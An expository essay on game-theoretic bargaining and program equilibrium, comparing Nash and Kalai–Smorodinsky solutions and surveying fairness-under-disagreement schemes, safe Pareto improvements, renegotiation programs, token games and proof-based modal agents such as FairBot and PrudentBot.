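Economists usually defend a bargaining rule by listing properties, called axioms, that it alone satisfies. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, sets out three that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules share:

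- **Weak Pareto optimality:** no other available outcome is better for both players.
- **Symmetry:** if exchanging the players leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or zero point of a player's payoffs does not change which outcome the rule chooses.

Nash added *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If some outcomes disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule must still choose it. He proved that only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with *monotonicity* and proved that only one rule satisfies the new set of axioms. Monotonicity requires that player 2 not end up with less when player 1's best possible payoff stays the same and, for every payoff player 1 might get, player 2 can now get at least as much as before.

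The two rules can respond differently to small changes in the three outcomes. Suppose first that player 2's payoff in A rises from 1 to 2. The product for A becomes 16, which exceeds B's 12, so Nash's rule switches to A. Player 2 then gets 2 instead of 3, even though the only change was an increase in one of its own payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still chooses B, because the smaller share in A rises only to 0.4.

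If we add a fourth outcome to the original payoffs, worth 32 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, Nash's rule still chooses B because the new outcome's product is 0. But player 1's best payoff rises from 8 to 32, which lowers player 1's share in B to 0.125. The smaller share in A is still 0.2, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to A. The new outcome causes this switch even though the rule doesn't choose it and player 2 has no reason to accept it.

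People disagree about whether this second switch is a fault. Nakamura reports that critics of independence think a rule should respond when a change in the available outcomes shifts the players' bargaining power, and independence prevents this. The objection is less convincing to anyone who thinks that player 1 gains no real power from an outcome that player 2 can always refuse.

No rule that satisfies the three shared axioms can satisfy both independence and monotonicity. The egalitarian rule satisfies both, but it depends on the scale, as the second table showed. An author therefore has to give up at least one of these five properties, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

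These theorems assume that the players can agree on lotteries, which programs can do if they read a common random sequence. In the example, an even chance of A or C gives the players expected payoffs of 4.5 and 3, which is better than B for player 1 and no worse for player 2. B, which three of the four rules chose, is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal. Programs using Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule agreed completely on the three outcomes, but they disagree slightly about the lottery. Nash's rule chooses A with a probability of about 0.55 and C otherwise, for expected payoffs of 4.88 and 2.79. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses A with a probability of about 0.52, for 4.66 and 2.91.

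Some rules compromise between the two solutions. Rachmilevitch studies rules that give each player at least the lower of its payoffs under the two solutions, and Nakamura describes a family of rules with the two as its extremes. These rules narrow the disagreement, but each program's author still has to choose one from the family.

### Ties and labels

None of this helps in the coordination game, because all four rules rank the two matches equally. Xu and Yoshihara explain that when lotteries are available, the symmetry axiom requires a rule both to treat the players alike and to give them equal payoffs in a symmetric problem. Without lotteries, a rule can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. In the coordination game, it can treat the players alike by choosing both matches, although each match gives them unequal payoffs. If it must give them equal payoffs, it can choose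 only the mismatches, which are worth 0 to each player. An economist describing which outcomes are fair can reasonably choose both matches, but a program's list must have a single outcome at the top.

Breaking the tie by alphabetical order puts XX first in both lists only if both programs use the names X and Y. If player 2's author calls X "right" and Y "left", alphabetical order puts YY at the top of player 2's list, while XX is at the top of player 1's. A rule that favours player 1 fails in the same way if each author calls their own side player 1. In both cases the two programs follow the same convention but end up with the conflicting lists that made every proof search fail.

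The programs can break the tie by chance. A comment beneath Slepnev's post *Freaky Fairness* points out that programs with access to each other's source code can settle a conflict by any procedure their authors agree on, such as a simulated game of chess, and can generate random numbers together. For the coordination game, each author could write a long random series of rock, paper and scissors into their program. The programs compare the two series, and the player who wins at the first difference gets their favourite match. If one author's series is random, the other cannot improve their own odds, so each player's expected payoff is about 1.5. The procedure refers only to "the winner's favourite", so the names of the actions don't matter, but both programs must still contain the same procedure.

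### Freaky Fairness

The post itself settles the matter with money. *Freaky Fairness* assumes that all payoffs are in dollars and that players can bind themselves to pay each other after the game. Each player submits a program that does the following:

1. Work out the security value of every group of players, meaning the total that the group can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
2. Check whether every other program is an exact copy of this one.
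3. If so, play this player's part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, then make payments so that each player ends up with its Shapley value.
4. If not, help to hold the players of the other programs down to their joint security value.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide what a group earns. It gives each player the average amount that the player adds to the group's security value, over all the orders in which the players could join. With two players, each gets its own security value plus half of whatever they can earn together beyond the sum of their security values. In the example with A, B and C, the programs use the disagreement payoffs of 0 as the security values. They play A, for a total of 9, and player 1 pays 3.5 to player 2, leaving each with 4.5. In the coordination game, each player's security value is 2/3 and the highest total is 3, so each ends up with 1.5.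 The programs still have to choose between the two matches, which exact copies can do by any fixed rule. The payment makes both players indifferent to the choice.

The argument here relies heavily on transferable payoffs. They give the players a common unit, so it makes sense to add their payoffs, and one player's payoffs can't be rescaled without rescaling the other's. They also separate how much the players earn in total from how they divide it. Without them, player 1 cannot compensate player 2 for accepting A.

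Even with money, what counts as fair depends on small details of the definitions and the game. Slepnev considers a game in which two players can earn 6 dollars together. A player's security value could be defined as what it can guarantee itself by moving first or by moving second. With pure strategies, one player gets slightly more than 3 dollars under the first definition, and the other does under the second. Mixed strategies make the two definitions agree, but tiny changes in one outcome of the game still determine which player owes the other a penny.

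A larger problem was Slepnev's claim that no group of players could gain by deviating together. In 2011, the reply *Freaky unfairness*, by a reader called benelliott, gave a counterexample. Three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with at least two nominations wins 300 dollars. The Shapley value gives each player 100 dollars, but two players can abandon the program together, nominate one of themselves and take 150 each. No other division would prevent this, because no way of sharing 300 dollars among three people gives every pair the full amount. Slepnev accepted the correction. A single player still gains nothing by deviating, so the programs remain an ordinary program equilibrium, and games between two players are unaffected.

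The second step also brings back the problem of exact copies. Slepnev joked that, on a naive reading, all future AIs would have to share a coding convention, such as tabs or spaces. Proof search could remove this requirement, but it could not substitute for transfers of money. For games without transfers, he expected many Pareto-optimal equilibria and no clear way to tell which is better.

### Programs with different standards

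If authors may reasonably choose different rules, their programs need a way to handle the disagreement. The simplest policy is for a program to refuse any outcome that gives it less than its own rule would. In the lottery example, a program that follows Nash's rule and one that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would then both get 0, even though the outcomes the two rules pick differ by only about 0.2 for one player and 0.1 for the other. But if a program accepts whatever the other side calls fair, the other side has an incentive to claim that larger and larger shares are fair.

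Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a policy between these two, in which a player accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In his example, two players play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first player considers 12 each fair, but the second considers 13 for itself and 11 for the first fair. If the first player accepted that split, it would reward the second for its self-serving standard. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The second can accept this too, because the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

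A program can apply the same idea to a single offer by accepting it with some probability. Suppose that a proposer and a responder must split 100 and each thinks it deserves 60. The proposer demands 60, leaving 40 for the responder. The responder thinks the proposer should get only 40, so according to a comment on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, it should accept with a probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. The proposer then gets just under 40 on average, and the responder just under 26.67. If both refused to take less than 60, both would get 0.

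In general, if the responder considers f fair for the proposer and the proposer demands some larger amount d, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below f/d. The proposer's expected payoff is d times this probability, which is always slightly below f. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which attributes the idea to unpublished discussion with Yudkowsky, suggests the probability (f/d)^1.01. With f at 40, this gives:

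| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 79.8% | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| 60 | 66.4% | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| 80 | 49.7% | 39.7 | 9.9 |

A proposer gains nothing by demanding more than the responder considers fair. The responder loses much more than the proposer, but accepts this loss to remove the incentive to make such demands. When both sides want 60, about a third of the 100 is wasted on average.

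Whether a responder gains by exaggerating its fair share depends on the proposer. If the proposer considers an even split fair and demands 50 regardless, a responder that claims 60 expects 39.9 instead of 50. But a proposer that reads the responder's code and maximises its own payoff will demand 40, since 40 is better than 39.9, and the responder gets 60. In an extreme version described on Arbital, a responder known to reject anything below 9 dollars out of 10 gets 9 from such a proposer. To deter exaggeration on both sides, the proposer must also be willing to lose a little by sticking to its standard.

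The penalty may also have to be larger than in the table. Suppose one responder in a hundred accepts every offer, and the proposer cannot tell which kind it faces. Demanding 80 then yields 40.1 on average, more than the 40 from a fair demand. A comment under Yudkowsky's post makes the general point that the penalty must be large enough to keep a few easily exploited members of a population from making exaggeration worthwhile. Squaring f/d would easily deter the proposer, but when both sides sincerely want 60, they would expect only 26.7 and 17.8.

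Stuart Armstrong suggested a rule with no penalty, in which each player gets what the *other* considers fair for it. If both players want 60 out of 100, each gets 40 and only 20 is wasted, which is better for both than random acceptance. The weakness is that a player's standard no longer affects its own payoff, so a player with even a slight preference for the other to do badly would claim everything. One reader called such players pirates and preferred a penalty because of them.

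*Cooperative Oracles* turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the players choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that belong to every set. One of the paper's examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here with every payoff reduced by 1, which the figures below add back. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8. If its own payoff is below 2.1, it insists that the other's be below 1.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. The best outcome acceptable to both is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30, which gives each about 1.77. Armstrong's rule would have given each 1.8, and mutual cooperation 2. When several outcomes in the shared set are Pareto-optimal, the procedure chooses one arbitrarily.

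### Whether there is a neutral standard

All these methods for handling disagreement assume that each program already has a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky calls his own definition of a fair outcome "magical", because the units of payoff are arbitrary and there is no canonical way to divide gains evenly. According to Arbital, nobody has derived such a definition from first principles, and doing so may be impossible.

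A reader of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* took the objection further, arguing that fairness is not well defined in game theory and that no consensus standard exists. Most actions are good for some people and bad for others, as when a firm dismisses a worker and lowers its prices. The examples in which fairness works well also tend to give the players equal power. But a selfish player who alone decides how to divide 100 dollars will take everything.

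The reply agreed that different standards apply in different places but defended fairness as a focal point. Selfish players don't have to value fairness to see that an equal split may be the only compromise everybody will accept. They could never agree to maximise one particular player's payoff, because the others would have no reason to go along. Yudkowsky likewise hopes that penalties for exaggeration will push everyone towards a "Galactic Schelling Point".

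This is a good argument for having some common standard, and for an equal split when players with equal power divide money. The argument is much weaker for A, B and C, where no equal split is available and more than one rule is defensible. The defender of fairness in that exchange favoured the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at the time, but was more confident in random rejection, which works reasonably well even when the players' standards differ.

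## Starting from a fallback and proving an improvement on it

Players who cannot agree on the fairest outcome may still know what happens if they fail to agree, or have a way to settle it. Their programs can then use an ordering of just two outcomes, with a better outcome first and this fallback second. If the search for the better outcome fails, the players get what they would have got anyway.

### Improving on an equilibrium

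In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Alex Mennen builds programs of this kind for any finite game. His players submit modal agents that can randomise. Each agent chooses among a few mixed strategies, depending on what can be proved about the probabilities of the other agents' actions. These probabilities must be algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients) so that the agents' behaviour can always be calculated.

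The construction starts from an equilibrium in which each player i submits an agent Mᵢ. At least one such equilibrium exists, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and each player can submit an agent that plays its part of it whatever the others do. If the resulting payoffs are not Pareto-optimal, Mennen takes a Pareto-optimal combination of mixed strategies that leaves every player at least as well off. He then gives each player a new agent:

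*If there is a proof that all the other agents play their parts of the improvement, play this player's part. Otherwise act as Mᵢ would.*

When every player submits its new agent, they all play the improvement, by the same use of Löb's theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate.

Two of the earlier programs are special cases of the new agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual defection as the fallback and mutual cooperation as the improvement, the agent is FairBot. In the coordination game, with the mixed equilibrium as the fallback and both programs playing X as the improvement, the agent is the program that plays X if it finds a proof that the other program does.

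### A fallback that ignores the failed proof

The fallbacks in these examples contain no proof searches, but in general Mᵢ may be any modal agent, and then the difficulty with ordered searches returns. If the fallback is a FairBot, for example, PA cannot rule out that the earlier search succeeded and that the opponent is playing its part of the improvement instead of cooperating, so the proof that FairBot needs may not exist.

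Mennen solves this by changing every search in the fallback. Where Mᵢ looks for a proof of some statement B, the new agent looks for a proof of "if the search for the improvement failed, then B". Logicians call this relativising the search. It has the same effect as adding to PA an axiom that the first search failed, as commenters suggested for ordered searches in 2010. If Mᵢ also tests its opponents against other agents, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot, Mennen changes those agents in the same way.

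We can see what this achieves by calculating the agents' behaviour in stages. At stage 0, every proof search succeeds. At each later stage, a search for a proof of B succeeds if B held at all earlier stages. After finitely many stages the agents' behaviour stops changing, and this final behaviour is what they actually do. Two FairBots, for example, cooperate at stage 0 and therefore at every later stage.

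Suppose that one player submits a different program, which first fails to play its part of the improvement at stage k. Through stage k, the other agents' searches succeed and they play the improvement. From stage k + 1 onwards, these searches fail and the agents use their fallbacks. The relativised searches disregard stages 0 to k, because the search for the improvement had not yet failed at those stages. The agents therefore behave from stage k + 1 as the original agents would have behaved from stage 0.

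This is why no player gains by deviating alone. If a player's program departs from the improvement, it faces the original agents. Those agents formed an equilibrium, so the player gets at most its original payoff, which is no more than its payoff from the improvement. If the program never departs, the player gets its payoff from the improvement.

Mennen finds the theorem unsatisfying because the new equilibrium is Pareto-optimal only if each player submits one definite agent. Suppose that a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma got 5 instead of 3. If the players randomise independently and with the same probability, they do best by cooperating three times in four, which gives each 2.125 on average. They could do better by choosing at random which agent to submit, because the agents could use their differences to decide which one defects. Each player would then get 5 half the time, or 2.5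 on average. But Mennen proves that agents of limited complexity cannot reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game of this kind.

The theorem has a more serious gap for players who write their programs separately, because it takes the improvement as given. Mennen proves that a suitable improvement exists and then builds the same one into every agent. In the coordination game, matching on X and matching on Y both improve on the mixed equilibrium. If player 1's author chooses X and player 2's chooses Y, both searches fail for the same reason as with conflicting lists. Both programs then fall back on the mixed equilibrium, and each player expects 2/3. This is better than the 0 they got from conflicting lists when each program defaulted to its own favourite, but the players still have not coordinated. They also need to choose the same fallback. If player 1's program falls back on always playing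 X and player 2's on always playing Y, they get 0 again.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Mennen's players know which equilibrium they are improving on. In many games, though, nobody knows how play would otherwise go, or even how likely each outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask whether the players can still find a change that is certain to leave none of them worse off.

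In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgement but cannot predict what the commissions will do.

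The parliaments can instead agree to instruct their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert with an army, both now demand it without one. A harmless dispute replaces the war, and every other outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

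The change is safe because the commissions fear the dispute even though it is harmless. If they treated it as harmless, they would have less reason to refrain. A rival that would have backed down under the threat of war might then stand firm, leaving the other country worse off than it would have been without the change.

The argument assumes two things about the people or programs who play the game. The first is that removing a strictly dominated action, which is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, does not affect how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the unit and zero point of each player's payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to other decisions, such as a friend's choice of which of two games Alice and Bob will play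 tomorrow.

The safety requirement rules out some attractive changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which default play may give one player 4 and the other 0, with either player as the winner. If these are the only two results and they are equally likely, each player's expected payoff is 2. Always playing another outcome, which gives both players 3, would raise both expected payoffs, but it is not a safe improvement because the player who would have got 4 now gets 3. For the same reason, a safe improvement in the coordination game must leave the payoffs of both matches unchanged. It can only improve on the mismatches, so it does not help the players decide which match to aim for.

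Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every safe Pareto improvement is the result of some program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least its threat point. Their programs can include an instruction to play a given game as the player's representative would. The programs use Tennenholtz's text comparison, with the modified game as the target, so they do not search for proofs. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that programs could use Löb's theorem instead.

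### Choosing among safe improvements

A game can have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which is best. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the unarmed commissions have another way of demanding the desert, and that Aliceland gets the desert peacefully if both use it. Aliceland would prefer to replace the war with this outcome, while Bobbesia prefers the original replacement.

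The authors suggest that being "dove-ish" lets a player benefit without solving this problem. A dove-ish player accepts any safe improvement the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement on it exists. In the desert example, any such improvement removes the war, so even a very compliant country gains from it. However, a country that knows its rival is compliant can demand the version that suits it best, and two compliant countries still need someone to make the first proposal. The authors add that a symmetric improvement may be focal in a symmetric game.

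### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) approach the same problem with players who do have probabilistic beliefs about each other's programs. Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff by its own beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong, so the programs may not form a program equilibrium. Their main example is a Scheduling Game, in which two players choose a time for a meeting.

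| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each player expects the other to give way, both may submit programs that always choose their own favourite slot. The players then miss each other and get 0.

A renegotiation program adds a second chance. It contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

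1. Check whether the other program's code has the same structure, with a default program and a replacement rule. If not, run the default program against it.
2. If so, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' replacement rules to that outcome. If they give the same replacement, play this player's part of it.
4. If they give different replacements, keep to the default outcome.

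If both rules replace every mismatch with slot 3, the players get 1 each instead of 0. The programs do this by inspecting each other's code and running the default programs, without searching for proofs. Unlike exact-copy programs, they can have different defaults and rules. But a program that behaves the same way but has a different structure fails the test in step 1. Proof-based programs such as FairBot avoid this restriction.

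DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never lowers its expected payoff by turning its program into a renegotiation program in this way, as long as the player is certain that the others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The result changes only if the rules agree, and it is then at least as good as before.

However, a rule that names a single replacement leads back to the original problem. If player 1's rule replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, the players stay at 0. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of replacements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's rule for announcing sets. If the two sets overlap, a selection function, which must be the same in both programs, picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. If the sets do not overlap, the default outcome stands.

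The paper argues that the players have no reason to prefer one selection function over another, because any result they could reach with one they could also reach with any other by narrowing their sets to that result. They still have to use the same function, but agreeing on one is more like choosing a common programming language than bargaining over a prize.

### The Pareto meet minimum

These sets guarantee each player their *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. The term comes from Matthew Rabin's work on communication before a game. If the players can use lotteries, the Pareto-optimal outcomes of the Scheduling Game are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Player 1's worst outcome among these is slot 2 and player 2's is slot 1, so each player's minimum is 1.

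Suppose that the default programs miss each other, for payoffs of (0, 0). The players can reach the minimum as follows:

- Player 1's program accepts every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These range from (1, 1) to (3, 1).
- Player 2's program accepts every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1, from (1, 1) to (1, 3).
- The two sets have only (1, 1) in common, so both programs choose slot 3.

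Player 1 can do this and still get slot 1. If player 2's program accepts every improvement on (0, 0), the overlap is player 1's entire set. In that set, (3, 1) is the best outcome for player 1, and no other outcome is better for player 2, so the selection function must choose it.

Accepting more than this could lower a player's payoff. If player 1 also accepted (2, 2), the selection function might choose it instead of (3, 1) against the same generous program, and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3. Player 2 would also have a reason to remove (3, 1) from its own set in the hope of getting (2, 2). So each player can safely let the other have its minimum, but may lose by offering more.

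The sets have to depend on the other program for a similar reason. Suppose player 1's program would reach (1.5, 0.8) with a program that also accepts (1, 1). If player 1 added (1, 1) to its set, the selection function could choose that outcome, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 1.5. Against this program, player 1 should add only outcomes worth at least 1.5 to itself and exactly 1 to player 2. It can add (1, 1) against programs with which it would otherwise get 0.

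The guarantee requires each player to be certain that the others will not punish its willingness to renegotiate, and that they will respond to the outcomes it adds, if at all, only by also accepting some of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player accepts additional outcomes when doing so does not change its expected payoff. These assumptions seem reasonable when the added outcomes give the other player nothing beyond its minimum. But they fail for a player who thinks its opponent takes any concession as a sign of weakness, and the paper leaves open how often realistic conditions would violate these assumptions.

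Further rounds of renegotiation do not raise the guarantee, even if every round must improve on the last. Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds. Player 1 believes that player 2 will concede more and more, and will probably end by accepting an outcome worth 2.9 to player 1 and 1.1 to itself. Player 1 therefore plans to raise its offer to player 2 by only 0.01 in each round, just enough to reach 1.1 at the end. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, it does the same. After ten rounds each player has 1.1, although each expected 2.9. A fair lottery between slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. With smaller concessions, the result can be arbitrarily close to (1, 1). This can provably happen in any bargaining problem of this general kind, so no higher payoff is guaranteed under these assumptions.

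In the coordination game, the minimum is also 1 for each player, which is more than the 2/3 from the mixed equilibrium. But no third slot pays 1 to both, so if the programs' sets have only (1, 1) in common, they have to produce it with a lottery that matches on X a third of the time, matches on Y a third of the time and deliberately mismatches the other third. Tossing a fair coin between the two matches would give each player 1.5, but only if both players accepted more than their minimum requires.

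### Token games

Some safe improvements are hard to carry out because nobody can check that the players are keeping to them. For example, a parliament cannot easily verify that the other country's commission treats a harmless dispute as a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game. Reputation or a legal contract can enforce these promises, so the players don't need proofs or access to each other's source code.

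The simplest such promise is to avoid a particular action. In one example, Alice would normally put loopholes into a contract with Bob, and Bob would insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. If Alice credibly promises to leave out the loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. Both players' payoffs are then exactly 1 higher than without the promise, whatever combination of high, medium and low demands they make, so they can be expected to bargain as they otherwise would.

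A *token game* allows more complicated improvements. The players first promise to play a particular outcome or lottery of the real game for each combination of tokens, which are actions that have no effect in themselves. They then choose their tokens, perhaps by writing them on paper and revealing them together. In one example, two countries claim a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

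| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Country 1 sends its navy, country 2 announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 1 announces, country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. The two games therefore differ only in the unit and zero point of the payoffs, and the countries should play them the same way. No country does worse than before in any row.

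The countries produce the new payoffs with lotteries over outcomes of the real game, which includes more aggressive claims that they would not make by default. Two of these outcomes are worth (8, −1) and (−1, 8). Playing the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives (5, 2). If both countries choose the navy token, they toss a coin between peaceful joint control, worth (2, 2), and a real naval conflict, worth (−10, −10). They cannot just promise to avoid the conflict, because they play the token game according to their true payoffs. The promise would make choosing the navy less risky, so the token game would no longer match the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier token games could remove the conflict, but only by having representatives act on payoffs that differed from the players' own.

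For games with two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show when a token game of this kind can help. It always can if every outcome that might arise by default leaves room for improvement. It never can if two or more of those outcomes have different payoffs that are already Pareto-optimal, as in the coordination game. There, each of player 1's token payoffs must be m times its original payoff plus b, for some positive number m and some b. The matches are already Pareto-optimal, so their payoffs cannot change:

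1. From the match on X, 2m + b = 2.
2. From the match on Y, m + b = 1.
3. Therefore m = 1 and b = 0.

Player 1's payoff from a mismatch therefore stays at 0, and so does player 2's, by the same calculation. The only other possibility is a token game whose every outcome is at least as good for both players as every outcome of the original. Each outcome would then have to give both players a payoff of 2, and no outcome of the coordination game does.

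*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players, depending on the tokens, destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or exchange payments with an outside party, as in an insurance contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that these methods did substantially better than earlier ones in their experiments.

If each player can credibly reveal what it would have done by default, the players can also promise to replace any poor outcome directly, without a token game. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a safe improvement of this kind exists whenever default play could lead to an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. In the coordination game, the players could agree to toss a fair coin between the two matches whenever their default actions differ, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.5 instead of 0.

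This promise is safe only if it does not affect the default actions. Suppose the players choose those actions after making the promise. If player 1 chooses X, it gets 2 when player 2 also chooses X and an expected 1.5 when player 2 chooses Y. If player 1 chooses Y, it gets an expected 1.5 when player 2 chooses X and 1 when player 2 chooses Y. X is therefore better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and Y is likewise better for player 2. So player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y, and the coin always decides. A player who would have got 2 because the other gave way now expects only 1.5.

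## Why whole strategies are hard to rank

The promise to toss a coin changed how the players chose their default actions, so an author cannot judge the promise and the defaults separately. This is a reason to rank whole strategies instead of outcomes. A strategy here specifies an action, or the probability of each action, for every program that the opponent might submit.

An ordered proof search can work through a list of strategies just as it worked through the procedures Foo and Bar, and two programs with the same list again carry out the top entry. Ordering the strategies is harder, and the 2010 suggestion to rank them left that to the program's author.

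### What an ordering would need

A useful ordering must meet four requirements. It needs a top entry, because a program that can always find a higher entry never acts. When both players use the top entry, the outcome should be Pareto-optimal, and neither player should be able to gain by submitting something else. Two authors who work separately should arrive at the same ordering, however they write their programs.

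Some of these demands are easy to meet while missing the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordering with DefectBot at the top resists exploitation, but two programs that follow it get 1 each. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program gives both players 2 and deters deviation, but two authors will rarely write the same text. PrudentBot does much better, and the authors do not have to agree on it, since an author who prefers FairBot will still get 2 against PrudentBot. Mennen notes that FairBot and PrudentBot form an equilibrium that the two players cannot improve on even by changing their programs together.

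Whole strategies can also break the tie in the coordination game. One such strategy is to compare random series to decide whose favourite match to play, but programs could also decide by simulating a game of chess between equally good players, or by many other procedures. These all have the same payoffs, so programs cannot rank them by payoff, and programs that use different procedures may not match.

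### No strategy does best against every opponent

A natural ordering puts one strategy above another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Barasz and colleagues found an obstacle to this ordering. For any two modal agents that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

To see why, suppose that agent F cooperates with some agent W, while agent G defects against W. Modal agents settle on their final actions after finitely many stages of calculation, so for some number K, the theory PA+K proves both facts. Now consider two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

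- One cooperates if PA+K proves that the agent facing it cooperates with W. It cooperates with F and defects against G, so F gets at least 2 and G at most 1.
- The other cooperates if PA+K proves that the agent facing it defects against W. It does the reverse, so G gets at least 2 and F at most 1.

Neither F nor G does at least as well as the other against both opponents. The same argument works for any two agents that differ, so this ordering doesn't rank any modal agent above another. Even PrudentBot doesn't rank above FairBot, because FairBot gets a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot gets 1 against an opponent that cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot.

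An author might reasonably ignore such contrived opponents and rank strategies by their average payoff against the opponents the author expects. That ranking would depend on the author's expectations, and the opponents worth expecting are programs whose authors face the same problem. Two authors would therefore have to predict each other's programs before they could agree on a ranking.

### Matching pennies

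A weaker requirement is that no opponent can beat the top-ranked strategy by a wide margin, even if that strategy doesn't do best against everyone. Mennen shows that deterministic modal agents can't meet even this requirement in matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

Given any finite set of agents for one player, the other player has an agent that beats them all. The proof follows the agents through the same stages of calculation as Mennen's fallback construction, starting from stage 0, where every search succeeds:

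1. Once a search fails, it fails at every later stage. An agent's action depends on finitely many searches, each of which can change from success to failure only once. The action therefore stops changing eventually, whatever the opponent does.
2. Let PerseveranceBot play, at each stage, the action that would have beaten its opponent's action at the previous stage. When the opponent settles on an action, PerseveranceBot settles on the one that beats it.
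3. PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because against some opponents it would never settle. But against a finite set of modal agents, all play has settled by some stage N.
4. A version of PerseveranceBot that ignores its opponent's actions after stage N plays the same way against every agent in the set. This version is a modal agent, and it beats them all.

For example, suppose player 1's agent plays heads if PA proves that player 2 plays heads, and tails otherwise. Player 2 submits PerseveranceBot, whose first action is arbitrary.

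| Stage | Player 1's agent | PerseveranceBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 and later | Tails | Heads |

The final actions differ, so player 2 wins. All play has settled by stage 3, so N can be 3.

Choosing an agent at random does not help. There are infinitely many modal agents, but one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any random choice puts more than 99% of its probability on some finite set. The other player can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set and so wins more than 99% of the time. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win with certainty. The game therefore has no equilibrium, since only one player can win.

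The problem disappears if the agents can randomise their actions. An agent that ignores its opponent and plays heads with probability one half wins half the time against everyone, and two such agents form an equilibrium. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and Mennen starts from one when constructing improvements. Duclaux and colleagues prove that an equilibrium also exists among deterministic programs when the original game has one without randomisation.

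Equilibrium alone is therefore a weak requirement and an easy one to meet. Even two copies of DefectBot meet it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Matching pennies is also an unusual test, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to coordinate on. The theorem rules out a deterministic top entry that is safe in every game.

### Three pirates

With more than two players, an ordering might also have to withstand deviations by groups. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together. Mennen gives a game that has no such equilibrium and resembles the nomination game that refuted Slepnev's claim about groups. In Mennen's game, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If at least two propose the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise the coins go overboard.

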